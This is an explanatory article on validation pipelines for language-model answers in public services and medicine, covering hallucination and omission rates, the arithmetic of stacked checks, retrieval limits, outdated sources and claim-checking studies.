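# Validation pipelines for language model answers in government and medicine, and whether they make the answers reliable

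## What a validation pipeline is and how to measure what it adds

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting a likely next word. Governments use these models to answer the public's questions about benefits, taxes and permits. Hospitals use them to draft replies to patients, summarise records and write discharge instructions. Because some of what the models write is wrong, these organisations often run a sequence of checks between a user's question and the released answer. This sequence is called a validation pipeline.

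Three claims about such pipelines are easy to confuse: that a system is accurate, that a check made it more accurate, and that a check exists. A system with a good underlying model may be accurate even if its checks add nothing, and a check may stop many errors but still leave too many. The third claim is the weakest, and developers do not always separate it from the second. Lin and Yeh (2026) are unusually frank about this in *meta-pipe*. Their software takes a review of medical studies through ten stages and stops at five points for a human decision. They describe these stops as ways of building trust "rather than proven quality improvements" and leave open whether human oversight makes the output better or worse.

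### Why a fluent answer can be wrong

A language model first learns to predict words from a very large body of text. It produces a plausible continuation rather than retrieving a fact from a verified record. *A practical risk framework for large language model use* explains that this is why confident, well-written output can still be false. Grammar and spelling follow patterns that recur millions of times, but a person's birthday follows no pattern and may appear in the training text once or never.

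Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, turn this intuition into a proof. They start with sorting statements into valid and invalid ones, which is easier than writing. Any language model can be used to do this by treating statements as valid if the model gives them a probability above some threshold. The sorting goes wrong where there is no pattern to learn, and the proof shows that the error rate in writing is then at least roughly twice the error rate in sorting, even if the training text contains no mistakes. In a simplified setting, if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, because these appear constantly. The savings limit for a little-used local grant presumably appears rarely, so models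 are prone to get it wrong, as they are with birthdays.

Later stages of training reduce these errors, but most of the usual tests encourage guessing. They give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that always answers outscores one that sometimes declines. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than the company's GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answered nearly every question and was wrong more than three quarters of the time, while GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

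Many public and medical systems therefore use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search step finds relevant documents and the model writes its answer from them. This gives the model the savings limit, so it doesn't have to generate one itself. But RAG does not remove the problem. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the same analysis, also covers models that search and retrieve.

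### One question, several faulty answers

To see how the faults differ, suppose a government page describes a heating grant of £300 a year for anyone who cares for a relative for at least 20 hours a week. Applicants with savings above £10,000 do not qualify, and applications close on 31 March. A woman writes that she looks after her mother for 25 hours a week and asks whether she can get the grant and how much it is. A good answer would be that she can get £300 a year if her savings are £10,000 or less and she applies by 31 March.

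| Answer | Grounded in the page? | Accurate? | Complete? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You can get £450 if your savings are £10,000 or less and you apply by 31 March." | No | No | Yes |
| "The grant is £300 a year for people who care for a relative for 20 hours a week or more." | Yes | Yes | No |
| The good answer, given after the government has cut the grant to £250 and left the old page online | Yes | No | Yes |
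| The good answer, plus "The grant is tax-free", which happens to be true but is not on the page | No | Yes | Yes |

The first and last answers contain hallucinations, meaning content that a model states as fact although it is false or has no support in its sources. The last answer counts under this definition even though it would mislead nobody. The second answer has an omission, which is a missing fact, condition or exception that makes an otherwise correct answer misleading. If the woman has £15,000 in the bank, the second answer is true but will lead her to waste time on an application that fails.

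Groundedness means that the documents the model received support everything in the answer. Britain's Government Digital Service, which runs the chatbot GOV.UK Chat, treats it as one of six criteria. According to the service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), a grounded response must strictly follow the retrieved content, a factually accurate one must agree with GOV.UK sources on all facts, and a complete one must include all necessary details. Because accuracy is judged against the government's own website, an answer that repeats an out-of-date page, as in the third row, could pass on both groundedness and accuracy. The review *Large language models in healthcare* lists the same weakness for medical systems, where retrieval fails if the sources are incomplete, outdated or irrelevant.

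Definitions also vary between studies, which makes published rates hard to compare. That review counts clinically important omissions as a type of hallucination, and warns that leaving out a contraindication (a reason not to take a drug) may do as much harm as inventing a fact. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, a study of discharge instructions, treats omissions and hallucinations separately. One source's "hallucination rate" may include errors that another reports separately or not at all.

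### The stages of a pipeline

The list below gives the stages in order. Few of the terms are standard across the field, and a pipeline may skip a stage or combine two.

1. Source and question limits. The organisation decides which documents the model may draw on and which questions it will take. A guardrail, meaning an automatic filter on questions or answers, can turn away an abusive message or a request for personal legal advice before the model writes anything.
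2. Writing. The model drafts an answer under standing instructions, for example to use only the supplied pages and to cite them.
3. Automatic checks. Software examines the draft. This may be a second guardrail or an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answer.
4. Human approval. A person must accept, edit or reject the draft. Some organisations rely on escalation, where staff receive only selected cases and the rest stay automatic. Either way, automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output against one's own better evidence, can weaken this stage.
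5. Release. The answer reaches the member of the public, the patient or the official file.
6. Monitoring. Staff or software look at released answers for errors, complaints and changes over time.

Sometimes it makes sense to remove the model from part of the work. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* describes a system in several Taiwanese hospitals that drafts notes for nurses changing shifts. In early tests, the model sometimes produced an average body temperature that nobody had recorded. The developers told the model to reformat only what it received, and required a nurse to review and confirm every note. They judged the remaining risk for vital signs unacceptable, so the system now displays the recorded readings directly.

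Testing a system before launch differs from checking each answer in use, although the same tool can serve both purposes. A test before launch runs the system on questions with known answers and yields a rate, such as 90% correct. The organisation can use that rate to decide whether to launch, but the test cannot stop an individual wrong answer afterwards. A check in use decides whether to release a particular answer, usually without a known correct answer to compare it with. It does not yield an error rate by itself, because the number of wrong answers released cannot be counted from a log of blocked ones. The Government Digital Service does both separately. An LLM judge and human experts evaluate versions of the chatbot, while guardrails before and after the writing step check individual exchanges.

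### What one check does to the error rate

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong, an error rate of 10%. A check then examines every answer. Its catch rate, the share of wrong answers it stops, is 70%. Its false-alarm rate, the share of correct answers it stops, is 5%.

The check stops 70 of the 100 wrong answers and lets 30 through. It also stops 45 of the 900 correct answers and lets 855 through. Users receive 885 answers, of which 30 are wrong. The delivered error rate, the share of released answers that are wrong, is 30/885, or 3.4%, and the check has blocked 11.5% of all answers. Writing e for the model's error rate, s for the catch rate and f for the false-alarm rate, the general formula is:

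delivered error rate = e(1 − s) / [e(1 − s) + (1 − e)(1 − f)]

The numerator is the share of all answers that are wrong but pass validation. The denominator adds the share that are correct and pass, which gives the total share of answers that the system releases.

*Odds Law* (2026) derives the same result in a form that is easier to remember. The check multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by (1 − f)/(1 − s), where f is the false-alarm rate and s is the catch rate. Here the odds start at 9 to 1 and the multiplier is 0.95/0.30, or about 3.2, so the released answers have odds of 28.5 to 1. The multiplier depends only on the check, which limits how much any single check can contribute. If the catch rate equals the false-alarm rate, the multiplier is 1 and the check only reduces the number of answers released. If the catch rate is lower than the false-alarm rate, released answers are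 less likely to be correct than unchecked ones.

The formula also shows why false alarms matter more as models improve. If the same check is applied to a model that errs only 2% of the time, the delivered error rate drops to about 0.6%, but 49 of every 63 blocked answers are correct. Staff who handle the blocked cases would spend most of their time on correct answers, and might well start approving them without checking.

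### Adding a second check

If a second check has the same catch rate and false-alarm rate, and its misses are independent of the first check's, it would stop 21 of the remaining 30 wrong answers. About 821 answers would then go out, 9 of them wrong, and the delivered error rate would fall to 1.1%.

Suppose instead that the two checks tend to miss the same errors, so that the second catches only 20% of what the first missed. It then stops 6 of the 30 remaining wrong answers, and the delivered error rate is 2.9%. In both cases the second check also blocks about 43 more correct answers, assuming it wrongly flags the same 5% of the correct answers that remain. When the checks share misses, blocking those correct answers comes with a drop of only half a percentage point in the error rate.

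The pessimistic case is often more realistic. In *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, Han (2026) explains that the first check removes the easy errors, so those that reach the second are harder to catch than average. Han gives a synthetic example in which half the initial answers are wrong and each check catches 70% of errors on average. Assuming that the checks are independent understates the failure rate by a factor of 1.6 after two checks and 20 after five. With five checks, the predicted share of accepted answers that are wrong is 0.24% if misses are independent and 4.7% if they are correlated. These figures come from a mathematical model and depend on the correlation that Han chose. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) give some reason to expect correlation in practice. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, they found that when two models on one leaderboard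 both erred, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

Some errors may get past every check of a given type. If that holds for one in five of the model's original errors, adding more copies of the check cannot bring the delivered error rate in the running example below about 2.2%. Han advises changing the kind of check, by using another model family, another source of evidence or an outside tool. In the heating grant example, a check that compares the answer with the outdated page will pass "£300" however often someone runs it, but a check against the current payment rates would catch the mistake.

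Running one model twice is the clearest case of near-duplicate checking. Lin and Yeh do this when their software selects studies for a review, but they say that agreement between the two passes measures how stable the model's decisions are and cannot replace independent review. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) treats as an open question whether the layers in a system with several kinds of protection fail independently enough to give real assurance.

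### Steps that depend on earlier steps

Although successive checks remove errors, the successive steps of producing an answer can add them, because each step builds on the one before. To answer the question about the grant, a system has to interpret the question, find the right page, pick out the relevant rule and apply it to a woman who cares for her mother for 25 hours a week. If each of N steps fails with probability ε, the chance that all succeed is (1 − ε)^N. For ten steps that are each right 95% of the time, that chance is 0.95^10, or about 60%.

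*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) states the formula's two assumptions, that steps fail independently and that the final answer is correct only if every step is. Neither fits a pipeline with working checks. Lin and Yeh, who quote the 60% figure for their own ten stages, argue that it substantially overstates the problem because people correct errors at the decision points, many errors do not spread to later stages, and the statistical stages run on conventional software that introduces no language-model errors. If later steps repaired 70% of the errors made at each step, the effective failure rate per step would be 1.5%, and ten steps would succeed about 86% of the time. Arbuzov, Dong and Bei (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, add that reliability over long outputs depends on a few decision points rather than on uniform accuracy throughout.

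*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), by contrast, reports that a model's earlier mistakes lead to further mistakes when they remain in the text it works from, and that prompting the model to verify its own work does not fully fix this. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to reconcile the two positions, using a simplified account in which each step multiplies the error it inherits by some factor and adds a little of its own. Old errors fade if the factor is below one and can grow if it is above one. Whether a later stage corrects an error therefore depends heavily on the information it has. If the search step retrieves the page for the wrong grant, the model may summarise that page faithfully, and the summary will pass a groundedness check. A caseworker who starts from the woman's question might notice the mistake.

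Similarly, an error rate per sentence does not give the error rate per document. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, Asgari and colleagues' study of AI-written clinical notes covered 12,999 clinician-annotated sentences and found a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%. If hallucinations fell independently on 1.47% of sentences, about a quarter of 20-sentence notes would contain at least one. But hallucinations may cluster, in which case fewer notes would contain any.

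### Evidence that a check helps

To show that a check improves answers, evaluators need to run the same model on the same questions with and without it, and grade both sets of answers by the same standard. If the model, prompt or source documents also change, evaluators can't tell how much of the difference came from the check. The Government Digital Service writes that its guardrails "significantly reduce risks", but its account is evidence only that they exist, because it gives no figures with and without them.

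In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) propose measuring verifier gain, which is the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share that would have been correct with no check. In the running example, verifier gain is 96.6% minus 90%, or 6.6 percentage points. They designed the measure for systems that keep generating answers until the check accepts one. If a pipeline blocks an answer and stops, verifier gain alone overstates the benefit because it leaves out everyone who received no answer. A fair report also needs the answer rate, the share of in-scope questions that receive an answer.

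Kalai and colleagues ran a comparison of this kind on the SimpleQA questions with four models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. With the check, each model answered each question twice and then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If they were not, the system declined to answer. The check reduced the number of correct answers as well as wrong ones.

Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. Under their scoring scheme, a correct answer scores one point, no answer scores zero, and a wrong answer loses L points. The first check in the running example removes 70 wrong answers and 45 correct ones, so it raises the total score whenever L exceeds about 0.64. An independent second check raises it only if L is above 2, and a second check that mostly misses the same wrong answers as the first needs L above 7. L may well be that high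 for a wrong drug dose, but it is unlikely to be for a wrong office opening time.

A single penalty still treats all errors as equally serious, so severity should be measured separately. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a test from 100 consultations between primary care doctors and specialists. Physicians rated thousands of possible actions for benefit and harm, and an answer could fail by recommending something harmful or leaving out something necessary. Depending on the system, answers could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. Omissions accounted for more than 80% of severe errors, so a check that looks only for unsupported statements would miss most of them. Hallucinations and omissions can be reported separately, as in a study of stroke care. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* found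 hallucination rates of 20.6% with several cooperating model agents against 33.6% with a single model, and omission rates of 24.5% against 38.5%. However, this comparison tests the framework as a whole, so it does not show how much any one check contributed.

The comparison should also account for the computing power or staff time a check uses. Those resources could have gone into a better model or better source documents, so Cai and colleagues list evaluation at matched budgets among the field's central open problems.

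Blocking an answer can also cause harm. Wu and colleagues included a hypothetical "do nothing" response to every case, and it had the potential for severe harm in 37% of them, a higher rate than any model they tested. Those cases were medical consultations in which somebody needed advice, and the figure would be different for questions about heating grants. But an evaluation has to record what happens to people whose questions go unanswered, because counting blocked answers as safe will favour whichever check blocks the most.

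## Limiting the sources and the questions before an answer is written

Limiting the sources and questions can prevent some errors before the model writes anything. RAG limits the sources in several steps. Each step can lose information the answer needs, and later steps often cannot restore it.

### Choosing the documents

The organisation first limits the model to a set of approved sources. Masanneck, Epping and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting*, tested this limit by putting 130 neurology questions to three search-based Perplexity models, first with the whole web available and then with only two sites linked to the American Academy of Neurology. Neurologists graded the answers without knowing which setup produced them. The limit raised the share of correct answers from 60% to 78% for the cheapest model, and from 80%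 to 88% and 81% to 89% for the other two. For these two, the share of plainly wrong answers hardly changed, and most of the gain came from partly inaccurate answers becoming correct. The questions also favoured the limit, because the researchers wrote them from the Academy's own guidelines, whereas real users ask about things that the approved sources do not cover.

An approved page can also go out of date. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy where official guidance had changed. They supplied the superseded document with questions that a model had answered correctly without it. With neutral instructions, this overturned 30% of a Llama model's correct answers and 37% of a Qwen model's. When the prompt told the models to follow the document, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. This is a problem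 for RAG, because telling a model to rely on the supplied documents is a standard defence against hallucination. Stronger models are also vulnerable. Supplying one outdated document overturned 74 of 83 correct medical answers from GPT-5.5.

Supplying only the dates made little difference. But when the prompt stated when the old guidance stopped applying, the two largest models tested on this switched to the current answer in at least 47 of 50 cases. For the heating grant, a note that the £300 rate ends on a given day would probably help more than a "last updated" stamp.

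### Splitting, searching and ranking

Software next cuts the documents into passages. Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, cut a 156-page German guideline on oral cancer into passages of about 400 tokens (words or parts of words). Each passage overlaps the next by 64 tokens. A cut can separate a rule from its exception. If the £300 rate falls in one passage and the £10,000 savings limit in another, the search may return only the rate, and the model will leave out the limit. Li, Padman and Krishnan (2026), in *Same Question, Different Source, Different Answer*, reduce this risk in a system for transplant handbooks. They give the model short handbooks whole. For longer ones, they search small passages but supply the full section around each match.

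A second program turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. It does the same to the question, q, and compares it with each passage, d, usually by cosine similarity:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

A value near 1 means the two vectors point in almost the same direction. The score measures whether a passage is on the right subject, not whether it is still in force. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy amended from "30 days" to "60 days". Both versions score almost the same against a question about the deadline. The paper cites VersionRAG, which tracks document versions and reached 90% accuracy on a test of such questions, compared with 58% for ordinary RAG.

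Many systems add a keyword search, which is better at finding exact names and codes. Vollmer and colleagues and Li and colleagues both merge the resulting lists by giving each passage 1/(60 + rank) points per list and adding up the points. A passage that comes third in two lists scores 0.0317, slightly more than the 0.0307 for a passage that comes first in one and tenth in the other. A slower model then re-ranks the top passages by reading each one together with the question. Vollmer and colleagues re-ranked 20 passages and gave the best five to the model that wrote the answer.

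Their search found 92% of the relevant guideline sections, but it covered only one document. Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, searched a far larger collection, including 23.9 million PubMed articles and 29.9 million Wikipedia passages, for 200 patient and exam-style questions. Only 21.8% of the top 16 passages contained anything a good answer needed, and for 31% of questions none did. A question about whether poison ivy is contagious returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and a Llama model used them in its answer.

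### When approved sources disagree

A system limited to official sources can still draw on sources that disagree. Li and colleagues checked for such disagreement using 1,115 questions adapted from real patients' questions and 102 handbooks from 23 American transplant centres. The language model Qwen3-32B answered each question separately from each relevant handbook, producing 48,056 answers. The same model then compared the answers in pairs, leaving out pairs where either handbook did not address the question.

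At least two handbooks gave materially different advice on 30% to 56% of questions, depending on the organ group. For example, one centre might recommend exercise six weeks after a transplant and another after eight to twelve weeks. Of the pairs that could be compared, 12.9% differed in this way and fewer than 0.1% contradicted each other outright. Most of the rest were compatible but covered different details.

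The share of questions with any disagreement depends partly on how many handbooks there are to compare. A general question had 5,151 possible pairs, while a question about pancreas transplants had only 55, so a disagreement was less likely to turn up. The labels are also uncertain. Two human annotators agreed on 73% of 200 sampled pairs, and the model matched them on 88% of those. Most of the model's mistakes were in distinguishing answers that truly differed from answers that only covered different details.

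Two centres with different rules may each be right for their own patients. A system that searches both centres' handbooks could present one centre's rule as if it applied everywhere. A hospital can avoid this by searching only its own handbook, but the average handbook did not address about three quarters of the questions asked.

### Writing only from what was found

In the last step, the model receives the selected passages with instructions for using them. Li and colleagues told their model to use only the handbook evidence, cite the section, and return a fixed "not addressed" message if the handbook had no answer.

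Models do not follow such instructions reliably. According to *Sufficient Context* (2024), models decline less often when they have retrieved text, and they often answer wrongly instead of declining when that text is insufficient. In Kim and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o cited fewer than half of the relevant passages it received. About 11% of its references, and 35% of those from Llama-3.1-8B, matched no retrieved passage. The researchers looked up a sample of these unmatched references and could not verify the existence of 13% of GPT-4o's and 77% of Llama's. The survey *SoK* (2026) cites hallucination rates of up to 33% for legal research tools that use retrieval, contrary to their vendors' claims.

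### Answer, ask, refuse or hand over

Question routing decides whether the system answers a question, asks for a missing fact, refuses, or passes the question to a person. The system can immediately answer a question about the amount of the heating grant, but if a user asks "Do I qualify?", it has to ask about their savings first because eligibility depends on them. It might refuse a request for advice on suing the council, and a message from someone who cannot afford to heat their home tonight should go to a member of staff.

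Models often answer a question when they should first ask for missing information. In an example from the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, Qwen3-32B answered a small charity's question about its tax deadline with the standard Self Assessment date. It did not ask for the charity's legal form, which determines both the return and its due date. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Su and Cardie in which models often identified a question as ambiguous when asked directly whether it was, but simply answered it in ordinary use. This suggests that a pipeline needs a separate step to check for missing facts.

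Tang and colleagues add that a model can detect an ambiguity only if it has information about more than one possible meaning. The question of who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book* has different answers for the 1967 and 2016 films, but a model with information about only one film cannot detect that the question is ambiguous. Their method prompts the model to list every plausible answer, write a more specific question that would lead to each one, and then answer those questions from scratch several times. If more than one of the original answers keeps recurring, the system should prompt the user to clarify. Retrieval could cause a similar problem, for example if the search returns only the English rules and the retrieved text doesn't mention that Scotland's are different.

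Routing can also take the decision away from the model. *PeerCoPilot* (2025) describes an assistant for American behavioural health organisations that uses GPT-4 to extract a person's age, income and savings, then applies fixed formulas to determine benefit eligibility. This keeps the model from making up a savings limit, but the result can still be wrong if the extraction is wrong or the formulas are out of date.

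Handing a question over to staff can mean only advising the person to contact them. *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (2025) reproduces the instructions for an assistant on food benefits in Indiana. The assistant should rely mainly on one policy manual, ask clarifying questions, and advise people to consult agency staff on high-stakes matters. It gives that advice along with its answer, so the person still receives an answer that may be wrong, and staff may never learn of the question. Later sections cover GOV.UK Chat's routing design and pipelines that use a model's confidence to decide what a person must read.

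### What refusals do to measured accuracy

Nishisako, Higashi and Wakao (2025), in *Reducing Hallucinations and Trade-Offs in Responses in Generative AI Chatbots*, show how much of an improvement can come from answering less. They put 62 cancer questions in Japanese to chatbots with no retrieval, with Google results, or with only the website of Japan's national Cancer Information Service. The website covered half of the questions. These are the results for GPT-4:

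| Source | Questions answered | Answers with hallucinations | Share of answers with hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 23 | 37% |
| Google results | 30 | 8 | 27% |
| Approved website | 22 | 0 | 0% |

The approved-website version correctly declined all 31 questions that its source did not cover, but it also failed to answer 9 of the 31 that the source did cover. Limiting the source raised the number of hallucination-free answers from 19 to 22 on the covered questions, but lowered it from 39 to 22 across all 62. A patient whose question the website did not cover therefore got no answer, whereas an unrestricted model might have given either a sound answer or a dangerous one.

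The Google version hallucinated in 27% of the answers it gave. Nishisako and colleagues report a rate of 13% because they divide by all 62 questions, including the 32 it did not answer. The rate of zero is also uncertain, since 22 answers without a hallucination are compatible with a true rate as high as one in eight.

### CitizenQuery-UK: models that rarely decline

General models seldom decline questions about public services. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) describes CitizenQuery-UK, a test built at the Open Data Institute with partners including NASA. The researchers collected 2,781 pages from GOV.UK and used the model Qwen 2.5 72B to generate 22,066 pairs of questions and expected answers. They based the style of the questions on posts from online forums and gave each pair an imagined asker with traits such as age, income and region. Three people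 checked a sample of 100 pairs.

The researchers then tested 11 models, most on 7,355 questions and the ChatGPT models on a sample of 500. A smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, split each answer into individual claims and checked whether the expected answer supported them. If the expected answer contains K facts and the model makes C claims, of which S are supported, the score is:

precision P = S/C; recall R = min(S/K, 1); score = 2PR/(P + R)

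A score of 1 is perfect. These are results for five of the models, without example answers in the prompt:

| Model | Mean score | Median score | Declined | Average claims beyond the expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5-Haiku | 0.873 | 0.923 | 0.38% | 16.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.842 | 0.923 | 0.71% | 8.4 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.815 | 0.897 | 0.80% | 5.4 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 0.810 | 0.956 | 0.20% | 14.2 |
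| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0.745 | 0.857 | 1.37% | 5.7 |

Every model's median score was higher than its mean, because most answers matched the government's information closely but a minority scored very badly. ChatGPT 5.2 had one of the highest medians and also one of the widest spreads. Users cannot easily tell when they have received one of the bad answers. The Open Data Institute published examples of wrong answers. One, from Llama-3.1-8B, was that adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate requires a court order. Another, from Qwen3-32B to a pregnant woman, was that a maternity grant was available in Scotland.

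No model declined more than 1.4% of questions. The software that detected refusals wrongly flagged about one valid answer in 150, so only Kimi-K2-Instruct's refusal rate was clearly higher than the software's error rate. Asking for shorter answers may not help. When the researchers added three example answers to the prompt, six models made fewer claims, and five of those six scored lower.

The scoring has weaknesses. Llama-3.1-8B was both a judge and one of the models being scored. The formula also counts supported claims rather than the separate facts they cover. If an expected answer about the heating grant contained five facts, six supported claims would earn full recall even if none mentioned the savings limit.

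CitizenQuery-UK tests general models answering from memory, not a deployed pipeline with retrieval and guardrails. It shows the kinds of errors such a pipeline would have to handle, although newer models have since surpassed those tested.

### The same model with and without retrieval

Vollmer and colleagues asked five models 50 questions about the oral cancer guideline, with and without passages from it. An LLM judge found hallucinations in 42% of answers without the passages and 4% with them. The passages raised average accuracy by 0.64 points on a five-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.80). Mistral Small 3.2 gained 0.94 points, but GPT-5 gained only 0.30, which could be due to chance.

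These numbers call for some caution. Three surgeons also graded the answers, but 98.5% of the time they could tell which ones had used the guideline, so their grading was not blind. The researchers had validated the judge against the same surgeons. The hallucination rates also depend on who grades the answers and how. In an earlier round, the surgeons flagged 1.3% of Mistral's unaided answers, whereas the judge later flagged 36%.

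Kim and colleagues found the opposite effect with their much larger collection. Ordinary retrieval lowered the share of GPT-4o answers without a factual error from 68% to 62%, and Llama-3.1-8B's from 39.5% to 38.5%. They then improved the search by using the model's draft answer as the query and filtering out irrelevant passages. On 1,278 published clinical cases, the improved version raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by 5 points over no retrieval. For GPT-5.4, ordinary retrieval lowered accuracy by 5 points, and the improved version still lowered it by about a point. Stronger models already contain much of the information in standard medical sources, so retrieval may add little except distracting text. Retrieval should matter more for questions about a local protocol or a benefit rate that changed last month, but these tests rarely include them.

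The two sets of results are compatible because Vollmer and colleagues' guideline contained the answer to every question, while the passages that Kim and colleagues retrieved covered only 40.7% of the facts a good answer needed. Limiting the sources can remove most hallucinations when the approved documents contain the answer and the search finds it, but retrieval can add errors when the search mostly fails. In Vollmer and colleagues' test, the limits removed about nine tenths of hallucinations. In Masanneck and colleagues' test, restricting an existing web search to trusted sites removed roughly two fifths of the answers that were not fully correct.

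An answer can cite a real source and still mislead. In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, GPT-4o described 400 mg as the safest single dose of ibuprofen and cited a study that had used that dose but had not examined its safety. Retrieval can also lead a model to leave out facts it would otherwise have told the patient. When the search failed to find support for necessary facts, Llama-3.1-8B's completeness score for those facts fell from 46.7% without retrieval to 39.4% with it. Such omissions are harder to spot, because comparing the answer with the retrieved passages would not reveal a fact missing from both.

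## Automatic checks on a written answer

Automatic checks on a draft fall into four families, which differ mainly in what they compare the answer with.

| Check | What it needs | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | The answer and a list of permitted links, values or formats | A pass or fail for each rule |
| Claim checking | The answer and a trusted source | A label for each claim, such as "supported" or "contradicted" |
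| Repeated sampling | Several answers to the same question | A score for how much they disagree |
| LLM judge | The answer, grading instructions and sometimes a source | A verdict or score, often with a reason |

### Fixed rules

A fixed rule is conventional software, so it gives the same result every time and takes almost no computing power to run. For the heating grant, one rule could confirm that every link in the answer leads to an approved page. Another could check that each number in the answer appears in the retrieved text. The second rule would reject "£450", which appears nowhere on the page, but it would pass "The grant is £10,000 a year", because the page contains the number 10,000.

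Citations need two tests because code can confirm that a quotation appears word for word in the source, but not that it supports the sentence it accompanies. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) uses an LLM for the second test, to judge whether the quoted words support all, some or none of a clinical claim, or conflict with it.

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) tested a rule-based checker on 416 faulty runs by AI agents in a simulated hospital record system. Each was a copy of a correct run with one error planted in it. The checker had access to the full record and caught 71% of the errors. It caught every tenfold dose error and every skipped laboratory test, but only 30% of mistaken units. It caught none of the cases where an agent had used a valid code for the wrong drug, test or referral, because no rule covered them. The agents ordered tests and drugs rather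 than writing to patients, so the results apply only partly to written answers.

Format rules are the easiest to write, but a well-formatted answer can rest on poor evidence. Rahman (2026), in *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation*, demonstrated this in August 2026 with 60 cases based on complaints to an American consumer finance regulator. The model GLM-5.2 made a decision on each case, audited it, and then tried to recover from any problem. It did this once with the original evidence and again with evidence that Rahman had compressed, partly removed or mixed with conflicting material. A format check tested whether each output was valid structured data with all the required fields. These are the results for the decision step:

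| Evidence | Valid format | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 30 of 59 | 30 of 59 |
| Compressed | 51 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Partly removed | 35 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Conflicting | 46 of 58 | 0 of 58 |

In all nine comparisons (three steps, each with three kinds of damage), the share of valid outputs rose and successes fell to zero, so anyone who monitored only the format would have recorded an improvement. The three increases in valid outputs with partly removed evidence could be due to chance.

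An output counted as successful if its format was valid and the model had judged the case valid, so a score of zero does not mean that every decision was wrong. Some of the fall may reflect the model correctly recognising poor evidence. The audit step reported a problem in every damaged case where its output was readable, but the recovery step never fixed one. The experiment used only one model, which produced valid output about half the time even with the original evidence.

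### Testing each claim against a source

A claim checker splits an answer into short claims, finds relevant passages for each one, and labels it by whether the passages support it. The approach goes back to FActScore, a 2023 method for scoring long answers. The pipeline can delete a rejected claim, have the model rewrite it, or block the answer.

The checker's instructions have to define support strictly. Under the prompt in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026), the checker labels each claim as supported, contradicted or not addressed. It may not use outside medical knowledge, so a plausible claim that the source does not mention counts as not addressed. Certainty is part of the claim, so "the patient has pneumonia" contradicts a record that mentions pneumonia only as a possibility. If a source gives a different amount for a grant and does not mention tax, "The grant is £450" is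 contradicted and "The grant is tax-free" is not addressed.

Checking an answer's claims against the source cannot find omissions such as the missing savings limit. *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026) therefore compares rewritten clinical notes with the originals in both directions. Precision is the share of the answer's claims that the source supports, as in the scoring of CitizenQuery-UK. Recall here is the share of the source's claims that the answer supports.

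The heating grant page has four relevant facts: the amount, the hours, the savings limit and the deadline. The incomplete answer gives only the first two, so its precision is 100% and its recall is 50%. Recall works well for a rewritten note, which should keep everything. A long government page contains many facts that a particular user does not need, so the check must first identify the relevant ones, which can introduce further errors.

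*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) reports the most detailed measurement on medical text. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about European heart guidelines from memory. The cheaper GPT-4.1-mini split each answer into claims and compared each claim with five retrieved passages, and GPT-5.4 rewrote any claims that GPT-4.1-mini rejected. The researchers ran the pipeline three times with each of four search setups. They examined all 606 initial rejections by hand, and a doctor confirmed the ones they classed as real errors.

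Only 284 of the rejected claims, or 47%, were real errors. Another 235 agreed with the guidelines, and the remaining 87 matched another source or a different version of a guideline. The checker accepted 14,274 claims. The doctor reviewed 100 of these without seeing the verdicts, which led to an estimate that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 6.7%). On these figures, the false-alarm rate, which is the share of correct claims that the checker rejected, was only about 2%. False alarms still made up 53% of rejections because most claims were correct to begin with.

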